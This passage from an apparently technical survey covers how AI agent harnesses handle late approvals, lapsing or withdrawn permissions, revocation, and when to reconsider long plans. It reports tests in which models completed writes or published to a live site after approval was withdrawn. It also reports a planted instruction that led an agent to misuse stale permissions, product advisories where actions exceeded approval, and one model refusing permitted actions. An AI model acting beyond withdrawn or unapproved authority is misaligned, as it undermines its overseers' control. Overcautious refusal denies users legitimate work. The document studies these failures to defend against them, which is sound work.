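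If neither is possible, the harness can only check as late as it can and accept the remaining gap. That is sensible when the action is easy to undo. The clean-up agent could move the file to a holding area for a month instead of deleting it. The colleague's job would then fail with a clear error, and somebody could restore the file.

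## Approvals that arrive late and permissions that lapse

At 10:45, the storage owner approves a request that describes the storage as it was at 10:00. The owner probably means "delete this file, because no job needs it", but the harness records only permission to send one particular delete command.

When an approval arrives late, the action must still be the one the person saw, and the person's reasons for agreeing must still hold. These requirements rarely conflict if the answer comes within seconds. After a longer wait they can, because circumstances may have changed enough to require a different action. Suppose a user approves a ticket at 500 dollars, but the price has risen to 550 by the time the approval reaches the agent. The shop will reject an order at the old price. If the agent orders at 550, it buys on terms the user never approved. If it asks again, the price can change while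 it waits.

### Four ways to handle a late approval

The table shows four designs and what each would do with the clean-up agent's deletion.

| What the software does when the approval arrives | What this can catch | The deletion at 10:45 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the stored call unchanged | Changes to the call itself | Goes ahead |
| Evaluates the call again under the current rules | Anything a rule covers | Stops if a rule protects files that jobs refer to |
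| Rejects the approval if it comes too late | Old approvals, whether or not they still hold | Stops if the limit is under 45 minutes |
| Checks the premises stored with the request | Failed premises that somebody recorded | Stops if "no job refers to this file" is one of them |

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools, 20 of which need approval. When an agent calls one of those 20, the system saves the tool's name, its parameters and an assessment of the risk. After the approval, it runs the saved call and continues from exactly where it stopped, to prevent "parameter drift". A language model that had to write the call again might write it differently.

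But the copy also preserves the old risk assessment. The system raises the risk level when an action affects more than ten records or overwrites published content, and either condition can become true while the action awaits approval. The agent can carry on with other tasks during the wait, so it may change the affected records itself. Thirteen of the tools reread the result after the action runs and compare it with what the agent intended, which can reveal a mistake but not prevent it.

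*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) treats an approval as new information instead of permission. A program checks each proposed action against a set of rules and returns "permit", "defer" or "deny". A deferred action waits for a person to review it. If the person approves, the program adds the approval to its record of the current state and evaluates the action again. The program can therefore deny an action that a person has just approved, for example because the rules became stricter during the wait.

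This keeps the action fixed and checks the reasons for it, but only those that somebody has written as rules. The clean-up agent's deletion at 10:45 would pass the rule "deletions need the owner's approval". The rule "delete only files that no job refers to" would stop it if the program had the current job list.

Faramesh can also give a permit a time limit, after which the program must evaluate the action again. This limit starts at a fresh evaluation, so it is safer than one that starts when a person clicks "approve". Without a fresh evaluation, the limit must start at the observation, as it does for queued work. An expiry alone therefore works poorly for human approval, because a six-minute limit would rule out nearly every approval from a person who takes half an hour to answer.

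The remaining design stores the reasons with the approval. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that records what the user has approved, the current facts, and which decisions depend on which. In one example, an agent is booking flights for passengers A and B when the user changes B's travel date. The program cancels B's chosen flight and everything that depends on it but keeps all of A's approvals. If B's new flight costs 120 dollars and the user had set a limit of 100, the agent asks only whether to raise B's limit.

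*Matoi* (Wang, 2026) presents a system of the same name that applies a similar idea to the analysis of what an action would do. In the paper's example, an agent is about to refund 73 dollars and notify a helpdesk. If somebody changes the colour theme of a dashboard, the system can reuse its analysis of the refund. If the amount changes, it has to repeat the analysis. If the refund limit falls to 40 dollars, the analysis is still correct but the refund is no longer allowed, so the system checks current permission every time. It never reuses the human approval.

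Reusing the analysis saved only 3.5% of the total cost in one implementation and 1.8% in another, compared with repeating every check on the same compact input. When a program does the checking, it can reasonably repeat every check. The stronger argument for rechecking selectively is that it saves time for people who would otherwise have to answer again.

### Evidence that belongs to one approval

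A system can check both the approval and the facts and still go wrong if it checks them separately. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives an example with a support ticket:

1. A manager approves a change to the ticket while it is at version 7.
2. Somebody edits the ticket, which becomes version 8.
3. A manager approves the change for version 8 and later withdraws that approval.

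The approval for version 7 is still in force, but version 8 is the current version. A program that checks only that a valid approval and a current version exist will find both, even though no valid approval covers a change to version 8.

Commit-time authorization is a rule that prevents this. In the same atomic step as the change, the service must find at least one approval that meets all of these conditions:

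- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it depends on are still current.
- Any steps that had to finish first have finished.
- The request matches the approved action exactly, including its target and content.
- Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that sent the request.

The approval that permits an action doesn't have to be the original one. If one manager withdraws an approval but another manager's approval for the same action meets every condition, the action can go ahead. The rule extends the commit guard to cover the permission as well as the record. Checking only the record's version would miss a withdrawn approval, because the withdrawal doesn't change the record.

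Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents stop on their own when an approval lapses. Five models worked on 18 tasks under instructions that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the software withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent then received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool that could report the current status. The table shows how often, out of 36 runs, the agent completed the task without valid authority.

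| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

(The figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out runs that Anthropic's service refused to answer.)

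The results in the column without a signal partly reflect the design of the test, because in many of these runs the agent had no way to discover the change. In 14 of the 36 runs, however, the agent could have found it with its ordinary reading tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without authority in 8 of those 14, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 9.

The notice worked almost perfectly for the three strongest models. Most of Qwen's failures with a notice happened because it sent the final write together with the preparatory step, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it in nearly every run, but made much less difference to the others. A harness that reports a lapsed approval is therefore safer than one that relies on the model to check for it.

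Models can also be too cautious. In a separate test, each model saw whether a record had passed a check and could only go ahead or abort. Qwen went ahead in 207 of 215 cases that had failed the check. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 4, but it also aborted all 54 cases that had passed, because it would not proceed without a fresh check, which the test didn't allow.

A service can enforce the rule without relying on the model's judgment. In a coding test, agents fixed a bug, tested the fix and published it. After the agent had read the approval, the release owner withdrew permission for the live site without notice. When the service checked only the code's version, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published without permission in all 12 runs, each time with code that passed its tests. When the service also checked the approval, they never published to the live site in 12 runs, and in 11 they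 then published to a staging site (a private copy for testing), for which they had separate permission.

Sometimes the model gets no chance to react to a change that happens while a write awaits approval. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, shows the record when the model requests a write, waits for a person to approve it, and then carries it out without checking again or giving the model another turn. In 23 runs, a relevant fact changed during the wait, and LangChain carried out all 28 pending writes without valid authority. In matching runs, an added check at the moment of commit refused all 28.

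An agent can also make its own approval out of date. In one case, each of the five models requested two writes to the same ticket at once, and both were approved for version 7. The first write created version 8, so the approval for the second was no longer valid, but LangChain carried out the second write anyway.

Whether that second write did any harm depends on why the approval was for version 7. The test tied every approval to the whole record, so the guard also refused 16 writes after a change to a field the agent had not read. Tying an approval to a version number causes the same needless stops as a version check.

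Standard tests of agents can miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro added a permission that could lapse to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models still made the change in all 12 of their runs, and every one of those runs got full marks because the benchmark's score depends only on the final contents of the database.

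### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Agents also hold standing permissions, such as access to a folder for the length of a task. The reason for such a permission often ends before the task does. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes ending the permission when its reason ends. A program called Portico sits between the agent and its tools and issues handles, temporary references that each work for one file or service and one kind of use.

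The paper follows a coding agent that has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it over into a second:

1. At the start, the agent can read and edit the first file and its test, and run that test.
2. The agent tries to read some packaging notes. Portico refuses, because the task never requires them.
3. The agent asks for access to the second file. The written description of the task allows this on request, so Portico issues handles for reading and editing it.
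4. The agent reads and edits the second file through these handles.
5. The tests pass, and Portico cancels the handles.
6. The agent tries an old handle again, and Portico refuses.

After step 5, the agent still has the second file's name in its context, but the name alone no longer opens the file. Only events the agent can't fake, such as the result of a test that Portico started, can end or renew the permission. The agent can't do either just by writing that it has finished a subtask.

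The main experiment compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. Afterwards, the agent could still read the temporary file in all ten runs of the version without withdrawal, and in none of the Portico runs. In six other cases, the Qwen3-Coder model received a planted instruction to use an old permission to write a file, alter a code repository or contact an outside server. All six attempts succeeded without withdrawal, and none succeeded with Portico. These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission without such an instruction.

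Withdrawing permissions can also prevent an agent from finishing its task. In 42 further tests of the mechanism, the version that kept permissions completed all 42 tasks, while Portico completed 31. Some permissions ended too early, and in other cases the agent had no way to renew them or didn't ask. The clean-up agent could lose access to the storage in the same way if its permission ended when it sent the request to the owner.

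A permission can also shrink because the world has changed, even if nobody edits a rule or finishes a task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that may trade alone because it tested well in calm markets. The system numbers each state of the agent's permissions. It approves an order under number 41, and the order waits in a queue. Then the market becomes turbulent and the old tests no longer justify the same freedom, so the system lowers the agent's trading limit and moves to number 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects it because it carries the old number.

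This is like a fencing token for permissions. It has the weakness of a version check, because even an order well within the lower limit must repeat the whole authorization, but that seems acceptable when permissions seldom change. Shajari tested the system with a simulated broker, so the tests don't show how often it would reject good orders in a real market.

### Withdrawing permission from work under way

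Suppose the owner approves the deletion at 10:45 and changes their mind a minute later. The harness can drop the delete command if it hasn't sent it yet, but once the command has gone to another agent or an outside service, stopping the original agent may not prevent the deletion.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a shutdown can appear complete when it isn't. An agent has placed a message in a remote queue and made a reservation with an outside service. The person in charge then cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token (the digital key it uses to identify itself) and sees the agent's program exit. But the message is still in the queue, and a remote worker collects it and turns the reservation into a purchase.

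Each of those confirmations was accurate but covered only part of the work. In both MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, a cancellation is a request that the other side tries to follow, so the underlying work may not have stopped. Revoking a token prevents new uses of it but may not affect a job already started or another token the agent passed on.

Zhu and Wang's method traces each piece of work back to the permission behind it, because stopping everything connected to the agent could also stop work that a remote worker is doing for somebody else. When somebody withdraws a permission, the system stops issuing new permissions based on it. Every service that could still carry out an affected action must install a fence, a check that rejects work under the old permission. The system must also account for every message between services, because two queues can both be empty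 while a message is travelling from one to the other.

The method then gives one of three answers: the old permission can no longer have any effect, it still can, or this is unknown. A timeout never counts as success. If a service offers no way to block the work, check its status or confirm that it has ended, the answer stays "unknown".

In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action still took effect in both runs with only a cancellation and in one run that only stopped new permissions. The action did not take effect in both runs that added a fence, after a restart, or when an old process tried again. These were small tests of the mechanism and used no real outside service.

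Even with a fence, a withdrawn approval may still work for a short time. If the approval and the record belong to different services, neither service can check the other in a single atomic step. In Santos-Grueiro's commit-time system, the approval service instead issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact action. The service that holds the record uses up the reservation in the same step as the change. If the owner withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the change can still happen until the reservation expires.

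The reservation can be very short. When 16 programs wrote to separate records at once, at least 99.69% of the writes went through with a limit of 300 milliseconds, but about one in twenty expired before they could take effect with a limit of 100 milliseconds. People rarely change their minds within a third of a second, so this remaining period matters little for human approvals.

An outside service that offers no such reservation is harder to deal with. Once it has accepted a request, it can act without checking with the sender again, so withdrawing permission on the sender's side does not stop it. The service may let the sender cancel the request, as Stripe did in the payment tests described earlier, but the cancellation has to arrive before the service acts. After that, the only remedy is compensation, a later action that offsets the first, such as a refund, and there is no equivalent for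 an email that somebody has already read.

### What agent products check

Current products differ in what they tie an approval to. According to Santos-Grueiro's commit-time study, LangChain 1.4.4 matches approvals to waiting calls by position in a list. OpenHands 1.47.0, a toolkit for coding agents, runs every waiting action after one confirmation. Neither rechecks the approval rules or the outside state when the action runs.

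LangGraph 1.2.10, a toolkit for agents that can pause, stores approvals with no expiry date and no way to withdraw them. If a person approves a step and the program resumes days later, the approval still counts.

OpenAI's Agents SDK 0.23.1 looks up the approval decision when the tool runs and ties it to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. This protects against a changed call, but the fingerprint stays the same if a job starts to need the file the call acts on. Claude Code's documentation describes a second check of where a file path leads, made when the program opens the file. This check addresses the kind of attack that Bishop and Dilger described in 1996. Codex's documentation does not state what a one-time approval is tied to.

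None of these checks covers the job list in the clean-up example. A developer who uses these products can add the missing check, as Santos-Grueiro did for LangChain with 187 lines of code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on agent permissions and names enforcing them when an agent calls a tool as one of two main unsolved problems.

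Security advisories show that these gaps have led to real faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 advisories, all for faults that the makers have since fixed, in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the person hadn't seen. In the other five, something changed after the approval:

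- OpenClaw ran an approved script after somebody had rewritten it.
- OpenClaw ran a different program because the list of folders it searches for programs had changed.
- OpenClaw worked in a different folder because a link now led elsewhere.
- OpenClaw ran a queued action after the rules had become stricter.
- Cursor ran a changed command under an approval for the old one.

The queued action most closely resembles the late approval. OpenClaw's fix checks the current rules when it delivers the action to the machine that will run it. The machine runs the action slightly later, so the rules could still change in that short gap.

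Older software has had the same fault. In 2024, the makers of Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically, warned that users could rerun a build whose script was no longer approved.

These advisories describe faults that could cause harm, but don't report that anyone was harmed. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they are also a poor guide to how common these faults are in other products.

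### How often to ask again

More checks can lead to more approval requests, and people who receive too many may start to approve them without reading. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users turn on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, which fits this worry. But experienced users may also have learned which tasks they can safely leave to the agent, and the data don't separate the two explanations.

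The number of repeated requests depends heavily on what triggers them. In the earlier example, a record changed every two hours on average and a premise broke every ten hours. Suppose the owner always takes 45 minutes to answer, and the agent needs approval for 100 actions. If the agent asks again whenever the record has changed during the wait, it must repeat 31 of the first 100 requests, then some of those repeats, and the owner receives about 145 requests in all. If it asks again only when a premise has broken, the owner receives about 108. The real number would be lower still, because the agent should often drop the action when a premise breaks.

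Wang and colleagues tested the effect of limited patience more directly. They took actions from earlier runs of airline and shop agents, changed some permissions or facts, and allowed each method a fixed number of answers from the user. The table shows the share of cases that ended safely and successfully.

| After a change, the program | Up to 4 answers | Up to 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the old approval | 25.0% | 25.0% |
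| Starts the approval from scratch | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Cancels all permissions | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Asks only about what changed | 91.7% | 100% |

Reusing the old approval led to unsafe actions in 702 cases. Starting from scratch led to none, but the agent often used up its four available answers before it had permission to act. Asking only about what had changed was safe and needed few answers.

Wang and colleagues designed this test for their own method, and fixed rules supplied the answers. It therefore shows how many questions each method needs, but not how carefully a tired person would answer them. Their tests with live agents and a simulated user gave a similar result, and asking for more approvals did not make the agent safer. Across 150 runs of airline tasks, a version that cancelled every permission after a change and asked again for everything missing made an unsafe change in 18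 runs, compared with 6 for the full method.

Asking fewer questions can also lead an agent to act unsafely. Suppose a user approves using a 500-dollar certificate to pay for a 348-dollar flight. If the certificate can't be refunded, the user loses the remaining 152 dollars, and may not have considered that loss when approving the payment. In the test with limited answers, a version that never asked separately about such consequences acted unsafely in 351 cases.

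A system can usually avoid both relying on old permission and tiring its reviewers, because a program can recheck most facts without disturbing anyone. The system should ask a person again only if the terms have changed, if the action now has a consequence the person hasn't seen, or if no program can check the reason for the approval. The new request should state what has changed since the last one, so the person doesn't have to look for it.

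The clean-up agent doesn't need to ask the owner a second question, because the harness can look up the job list and show the owner the result. A second question would make sense if the owner had agreed for a reason that isn't recorded anywhere, such as a colleague's remark that the project was over.

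## When to keep to a long plan and when to reconsider it

The clean-up agent has only one action waiting, but an agent that moves a company's files to new storage might follow a plan of fifty steps that takes all day. Many of the facts behind the plan can change before the last step. Reworking the whole plan before every step would take up most of the day, but if the agent never reworks it, it may spend hours on steps that no longer make sense.

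An agent reconsiders a plan when it stops carrying it out to ask whether it is still the right one. This takes longer than checking a single premise because the agent has to weigh alternatives, and its other information gets older in the meantime.

### Bratman's case for keeping to a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, argued that intentions are useful because they resist reconsideration. His argument runs roughly as follows:

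1. People have limited time and attention, so they can't weigh all their options at every moment.
2. What they should do now often depends on what they and other people will do later. For example, a train ticket is worth buying only if the buyer will travel.
3. Deciding in advance helps with both problems. People can think when they have time, and then they and others can rely on the decision.
4. A decision made in advance helps only if it usually stays made. Someone who reopens it at every piece of news has to do the thinking again, and nobody can rely on them.
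5. It is therefore reasonable to have a habit of not reconsidering intentions without a special reason.

Intentions also save thought by ruling out options. Someone who intends to catch the morning train doesn't need to consider an invitation to lunch at home that day.

One objection is that this habit can make a person persist irrationally. Suppose a driver has decided to take the motorway and hears a traffic report on the way. A minute's thought would show that another road is now faster, but the driver doesn't reconsider and arrives late. It seems odd to call this rational when the driver had the information to do better.

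Bratman replies that we should judge the habit rather than the single case. If the driver's habit of ignoring most traffic reports works well over many journeys, following it was reasonable, even though it gave a bad result this time. But a foolish decision doesn't become sensible just because somebody has made it. Bratman also holds that intentions must fit with beliefs, so a driver who believes the motorway is closed can't reasonably go on intending to use it.

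A critic can answer that keeping to a habit where it plainly fails is mere rule-following. If the driver can see the failure at a glance, a good habit would include stopping to think, but constantly looking for failures that take real thought to see would use up the effort the habit saves. Bratman's reply suits software agents especially well, because a developer actually chooses one policy for thousands of runs and can judge it by the total result.

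Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the idea into a design for computer agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. The agent's current plans filter out options that conflict with them, but events on a preset list, chosen because they are easy to detect, can override the filter and make the agent reconsider. The design works only if the list includes the events that should prompt the agent to reconsider.

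### Recording what each step needs

Robot researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had already found one way to decide which events matter. In 1972, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson described the triangle table in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. It stores a plan together with the facts that each step needs and produces. From these, a program can work out what must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed from any given step.

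The table below shows those conditions for a robot in an office that has to fetch a parcel from a storeroom. (The original format is triangular because each step's results can serve only the steps after it.)

| Next step | What must be true for the rest of the plan to work |
|---|---|
| 1. Go into the storeroom | The robot is in the office, the door is open, the parcel is in the storeroom |
| 2. Pick up the parcel | The robot and the parcel are in the storeroom, the door is open |
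| 3. Carry the parcel to the office | The robot is in the storeroom and holding the parcel, the door is open |
| None: the task is done | The parcel is in the office |

The program that executes the plan starts at the bottom of the table and works upwards until it finds a row that is entirely true. It carries out that row's step, then checks the table again. If the robot drops the parcel, row 3 becomes false but row 2 is still true, so the robot picks the parcel up again. If a person has already brought the parcel to the office, the last row is true and the robot stops. If somebody closes the door while the robot is in the storeroom, no row is true and the robot needs a new plan. The robot discovers this before it picks up the parcel, although it doesn't need the door again until the third step. If somebody paints the storeroom, the robot carries on because no row depends on the room's colour.

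Fikes (1971) introduced PLANEX1 in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*. This program carries out only the part of a plan that the task still needs. Nilsson (1985) later argued in *Triangle Tables* that the reasons for the triangle table format still seemed relevant, and proposed a general robot-programming language based on it.

The method has two main limits. A true row shows that the plan can still work, but not that it is still the best plan. If an identical parcel arrives in the office next door, the robot will walk to the storeroom anyway. The method also needs a formal description of every action. The planning program, STRIPS, had a list of what each action requires and changes, so it could fill in the table automatically. But a language model usually writes its plan in ordinary sentences and often leaves out the facts each step depends on.

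### Bold and cautious agents

Tileworld is a simulated grid in which a robot scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear. *Introducing the Tileworld* presents it as a way to test strategies for deciding when to think, because the experimenter can adjust both the robot and its world. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version to compare degrees of commitment to a plan, varying how quickly the world changed and how long planning took. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it makes another, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity.

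Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time rechecking plans that were still good. Cautious agents improved relative to bold ones when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, because they could abandon a hole that had vanished or switch to a nearer one. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that kept to their plans but reacted to particular events, such as the target disappearing. These did better than agents that ignored such events.

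A simple calculation shows why. Suppose every hole is ten one-second moves away and disappears at a random moment, and there is always another hole at the same distance. The bold agent plans once per hole and makes all ten moves. The cautious agent plans before every move and gives up as soon as its hole vanishes. The third agent also plans once per hole, but it receives a signal when its hole vanishes and spends no time checking for it. The table shows how many holes each would fill in 1,000 seconds.

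| Planning time | Average life of a hole | Bold | Cautious | Bold with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 82 | 33 | 83 |
| 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 25 | 5 | 43 |
| 0.1 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 98 | 90 | 99 |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 36 | 50 | 57 |

The cautious agent beats the bold one only in the last row. With two seconds of planning before each move, it needs 30 seconds to reach a hole that lasts ten seconds on average, so a fast-changing world hurts it more than it hurts the bold agent. The agent with the signal does best in every row, although real signals are rarely free or complete. (The calculation leaves out nearer holes, which would help the cautious agent.)

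Tileworld's designers later repeated and extended these experiments, and found that the value of keeping to a plan depended strongly on the environment. Other researchers defined the ideal agent as one that reconsiders exactly when doing so would change its plan. No agent can follow this rule directly, because the only sure way to learn whether reconsidering would change the plan is to reconsider. Practical methods therefore estimate whether the plan would change. Some treat reconsideration as one more computation and apply Russell and Wefald's test of whether its expected benefit outweighs the time it takes.

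If the agent has no signal, it can review its plan at regular intervals. Suppose a review takes c seconds, the agent works for k seconds between reviews, and events that make its current work useless arrive at an average rate r. The reviews take up about c/k of the agent's time. Each bad event wastes half an interval on average, which adds r k/2. The total loss is smallest when

k = √(2c / r).

Engineers use the same formula to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. If a review takes ten seconds and one bad event happens an hour, the agent should review its plan about every four and a half minutes and will lose about 7% of its time. With one bad event a day, it should review every 22 minutes and will lose 1.5%. Because the formula uses a square root, the agent needs to review only ten times as often when bad events are a hundred times as frequent. The formula covers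 only wasted time, so the agent should still do a separate check just before any step it can't undo.

### Agents that see the news and carry on

A signal helps only if the agent reacts to it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents use relevant information that they weren't looking for. They put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In two of the three sets of tasks, the solution was in a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder, and in the third, it was available through a command described as returning the complete solution.

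| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it tried to read or use it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | Over 90% | At most 6% |

The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A. When gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 came across a solution and didn't use it, the researchers had GLM-4.7 classify what the agent wrote afterwards. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Usually the agent either didn't mention the solution or mentioned it and continued with its original plan.

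The agents used the information more often when something drew their attention to it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of runs, rising to 53% when the software prompted it, as soon as it found the solution, to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant, and to 95% when the task included an instruction to run the file. Longer reasoning also helped. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of extra training, including one in which files disappeared and came back in the middle of a task, but none helped.

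Ignoring a planted answer is less serious than ignoring a failed premise, because the agent can still do the task without the answer. A model might also regard using the planted answer as cheating, though its written reasoning rarely suggested this. But evidence that a plan is out of date often appears in the same way, in the output of a command the agent ran for another reason.

### Changes in the middle of a task

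*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on plans that stop working partway through. It contains 227 tasks in simulated settings such as travel and deliveries, each confirmed to include a change that defeats the original plan. In one, an agent has to send insulin to a clinic, but the clinic shortens its opening hours after the vehicle leaves. The agent can discover this by looking up the hours, and then has to arrange a faster delivery. In 30 of the tasks, the change leaves no solution, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user.

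The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 35.4% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 in 34.5%. Claude's success rate was 42% on easy tasks, which need at most one correction, and 24% on hard ones, where one problem leads to others. It gave the right answer on 52% of the impossible tasks. Of the three models given eight attempts per task, the best solved fewer than half the tasks. Hui and colleagues also reran four models without the changes. All four did better, so ordinary difficulty doesn't explain all the failures.

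The researchers compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring mistakes. Agents repeated calls from the old plan without checking what had changed. They misread the cause of a failure, for example by treating a new restriction as a mistyped parameter. They stopped after one correction without checking that the whole task was complete. The researchers call the first mistake dominant but give no counts.

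They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples edited to remove these mistakes. This and further training by trial and error raised its score from 10.6% to 27.2%, about level with the much larger GLM-5.1. The editing improved efficiency more than success. Before the trial-and-error training, the model scored 23.1% and made 33 tool calls per task when trained on unedited examples, compared with 25.1% and 15 calls when trained on edited ones.

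The old plan's text may itself hold an agent back. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) examines what an agent should keep when its goal changes halfway. In 120 runs on STT-Arena tasks, GPT-5 passed 11% of the time when it started over. It did no better when it kept its completed work and the full message history. When it kept the completed work but the software replaced the history with a statement of what was done and what remained, it passed 52% of the time.

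The summary has to leave out work that the new goal has overturned. In 150 other cases, the new goal conflicted with something already finished, and keeping all the finished work failed every time. A model that judged each finished part separately gave the right result in 99.3% of cases.

Agents also need a new plan when a tool breaks. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks, each with a normal version and four faulty ones. A faulty tool either returns an error message or silently returns a wrong value, such as a negative number of items in stock. The fault either disappears when the agent retries or is permanent. The table shows the average recovery rate of nine models when their instructions warned them that tools might fail. Giving up sensibly counted as recovery when there was no other way to complete the task.

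| Fault | Disappears on retry | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Silent wrong value | 28% | 18% |

The warning made a large difference to the strongest models. When there were silent faults that a retry would fix, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 7% of tasks without the warning and 43% with it, compared with 71% when nothing was wrong. An outdated price or job list also produces no error message, and it should be even harder to spot than a negative stock count because it looks normal.

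Increasing model size may not solve this quickly. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on undisturbed tasks but only 5 points in recovery. Six models from different makers are too few for a firm estimate, and none of the tests described here used the strongest models of late 2026.

### Cancelled and rescheduled steps

Sometimes the user changes the plan, and the agent only has to remember the change and act on it at the right time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this with a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides which of its errands are due. Over the week, the user cancels two errands, three get a different trigger and six move to another time. Some triggers appear only if the agent checks a clock, an inbox or another source.

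Eight models took the test in eight set-ups. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 79.1%, on a measure that penalises both missed errands and wrong ones. (The paper's abstract gives its best score as 65.1%, but that is the average of all eight models in the best set-up.)

Agents did much worse on errands that had changed. Without any aid, they carried out 37.5% of them at the right step. A to-do list that the agent updated itself raised this to 41.7%, and prompts every 30 simulated minutes to check for news raised it to 47.2%. The percentages fit 72 cases, nine for each model, so the improvement from 37.5% to 47.2% is seven errands. The regular prompts also raised the number of wrong actions from 199 to 489. A set-up with several cooperating agents looked things up 1,661 times, compared with 106 for the unaided agents, but carried out only 20.8% of the changed errands. Liu and Gabriel don't report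 separately how often agents carried out a cancelled errand.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tests how the surrounding software should handle such changes. In the main test, a user takes an agent through a purchasing project. Halfway through, the user cancels one step and changes which steps depend on which. The user also mentions finished steps again without asking the agent to repeat them. The agent succeeds only if it carries out each required step exactly once and does nothing else. The table shows results for Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects.

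| What the software does | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the plan in the conversation | 38% | 80% |
| Also shows an accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| Instead states what the plan requires for this request | 84% | 88% |
| Also blocks actions that break the plan | 98% | 95% |

An accurate checklist often didn't stop the model from repeating a step already marked as done. Stating the conclusion worked better, as it did with the medical appointment that had passed.

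Blocking is only as reliable as the software that decides what to block. When the researchers reworded the user's requests, the software sometimes matched a request to the wrong step, and success with blocking fell from 100% to 78%. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise a trigger in ordinary text, Qwen3-235B did best with a checklist alone. With a smaller model, one form of blocking refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were correct. Software can therefore safely block a step that the user has cancelled, but the model should usually judge whether news matters.

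### What a plan should carry

A plan is easy to check if it lists its premises, the steps each premise supports and the events that should prompt a review. The clean-up agent might plan to copy the old file to an archive, get the owner's permission and then delete the original.

| Premise | Step it supports | Event that prompts a fresh look |
|---|---|---|
| The archive has room for the file | Copying | The archive reports that it is nearly full |
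| The archive copy is complete | Deletion | Somebody changes or removes the copy |
| No job refers to the file | Deletion | Somebody adds or edits a job |
| The owner wants the space freed | All steps | The owner sends a message, or the day ends |

The harness can watch for these events, or compare version numbers between steps if a system sends no notices. Either method takes far less time than a model step. The harness needs to call the model only when an event matches the list. It can also name the affected step, so the model doesn't have to find the event in a long output. As in a triangle table, a premise drops off the list when the last step that needs it is finished. For example, once the agent has copied the file, it no longer matters whether the archive is full.

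The model can draft the list of premises when it makes the plan, because its reasons are available then. None of these studies tested how well models do this, and a draft will probably leave some premises out. The agent therefore still needs to review the whole plan occasionally, at intervals estimated with the square-root formula. It should also look for a better plan during that review, since checking the list can't reveal one.

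With such a list, the clean-up agent would learn about the new job at 10:30, when the colleague adds it, instead of at 10:45. The harness matches the event to the third premise and notifies the model that the deletion is no longer justified. The agent can then withdraw its request before the owner has read it. The archive copy can stay, because copying the file never depended on the job list.

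## Several agents changing the same things

The colleague who starts a job at 10:30 could be another agent. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a collection of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from coding agents, of which 79% were open at the same time as another agent's. Many overlaps are harmless, but two agents can each do their task correctly and their combined result can still be wrong.

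### A repair and a copy

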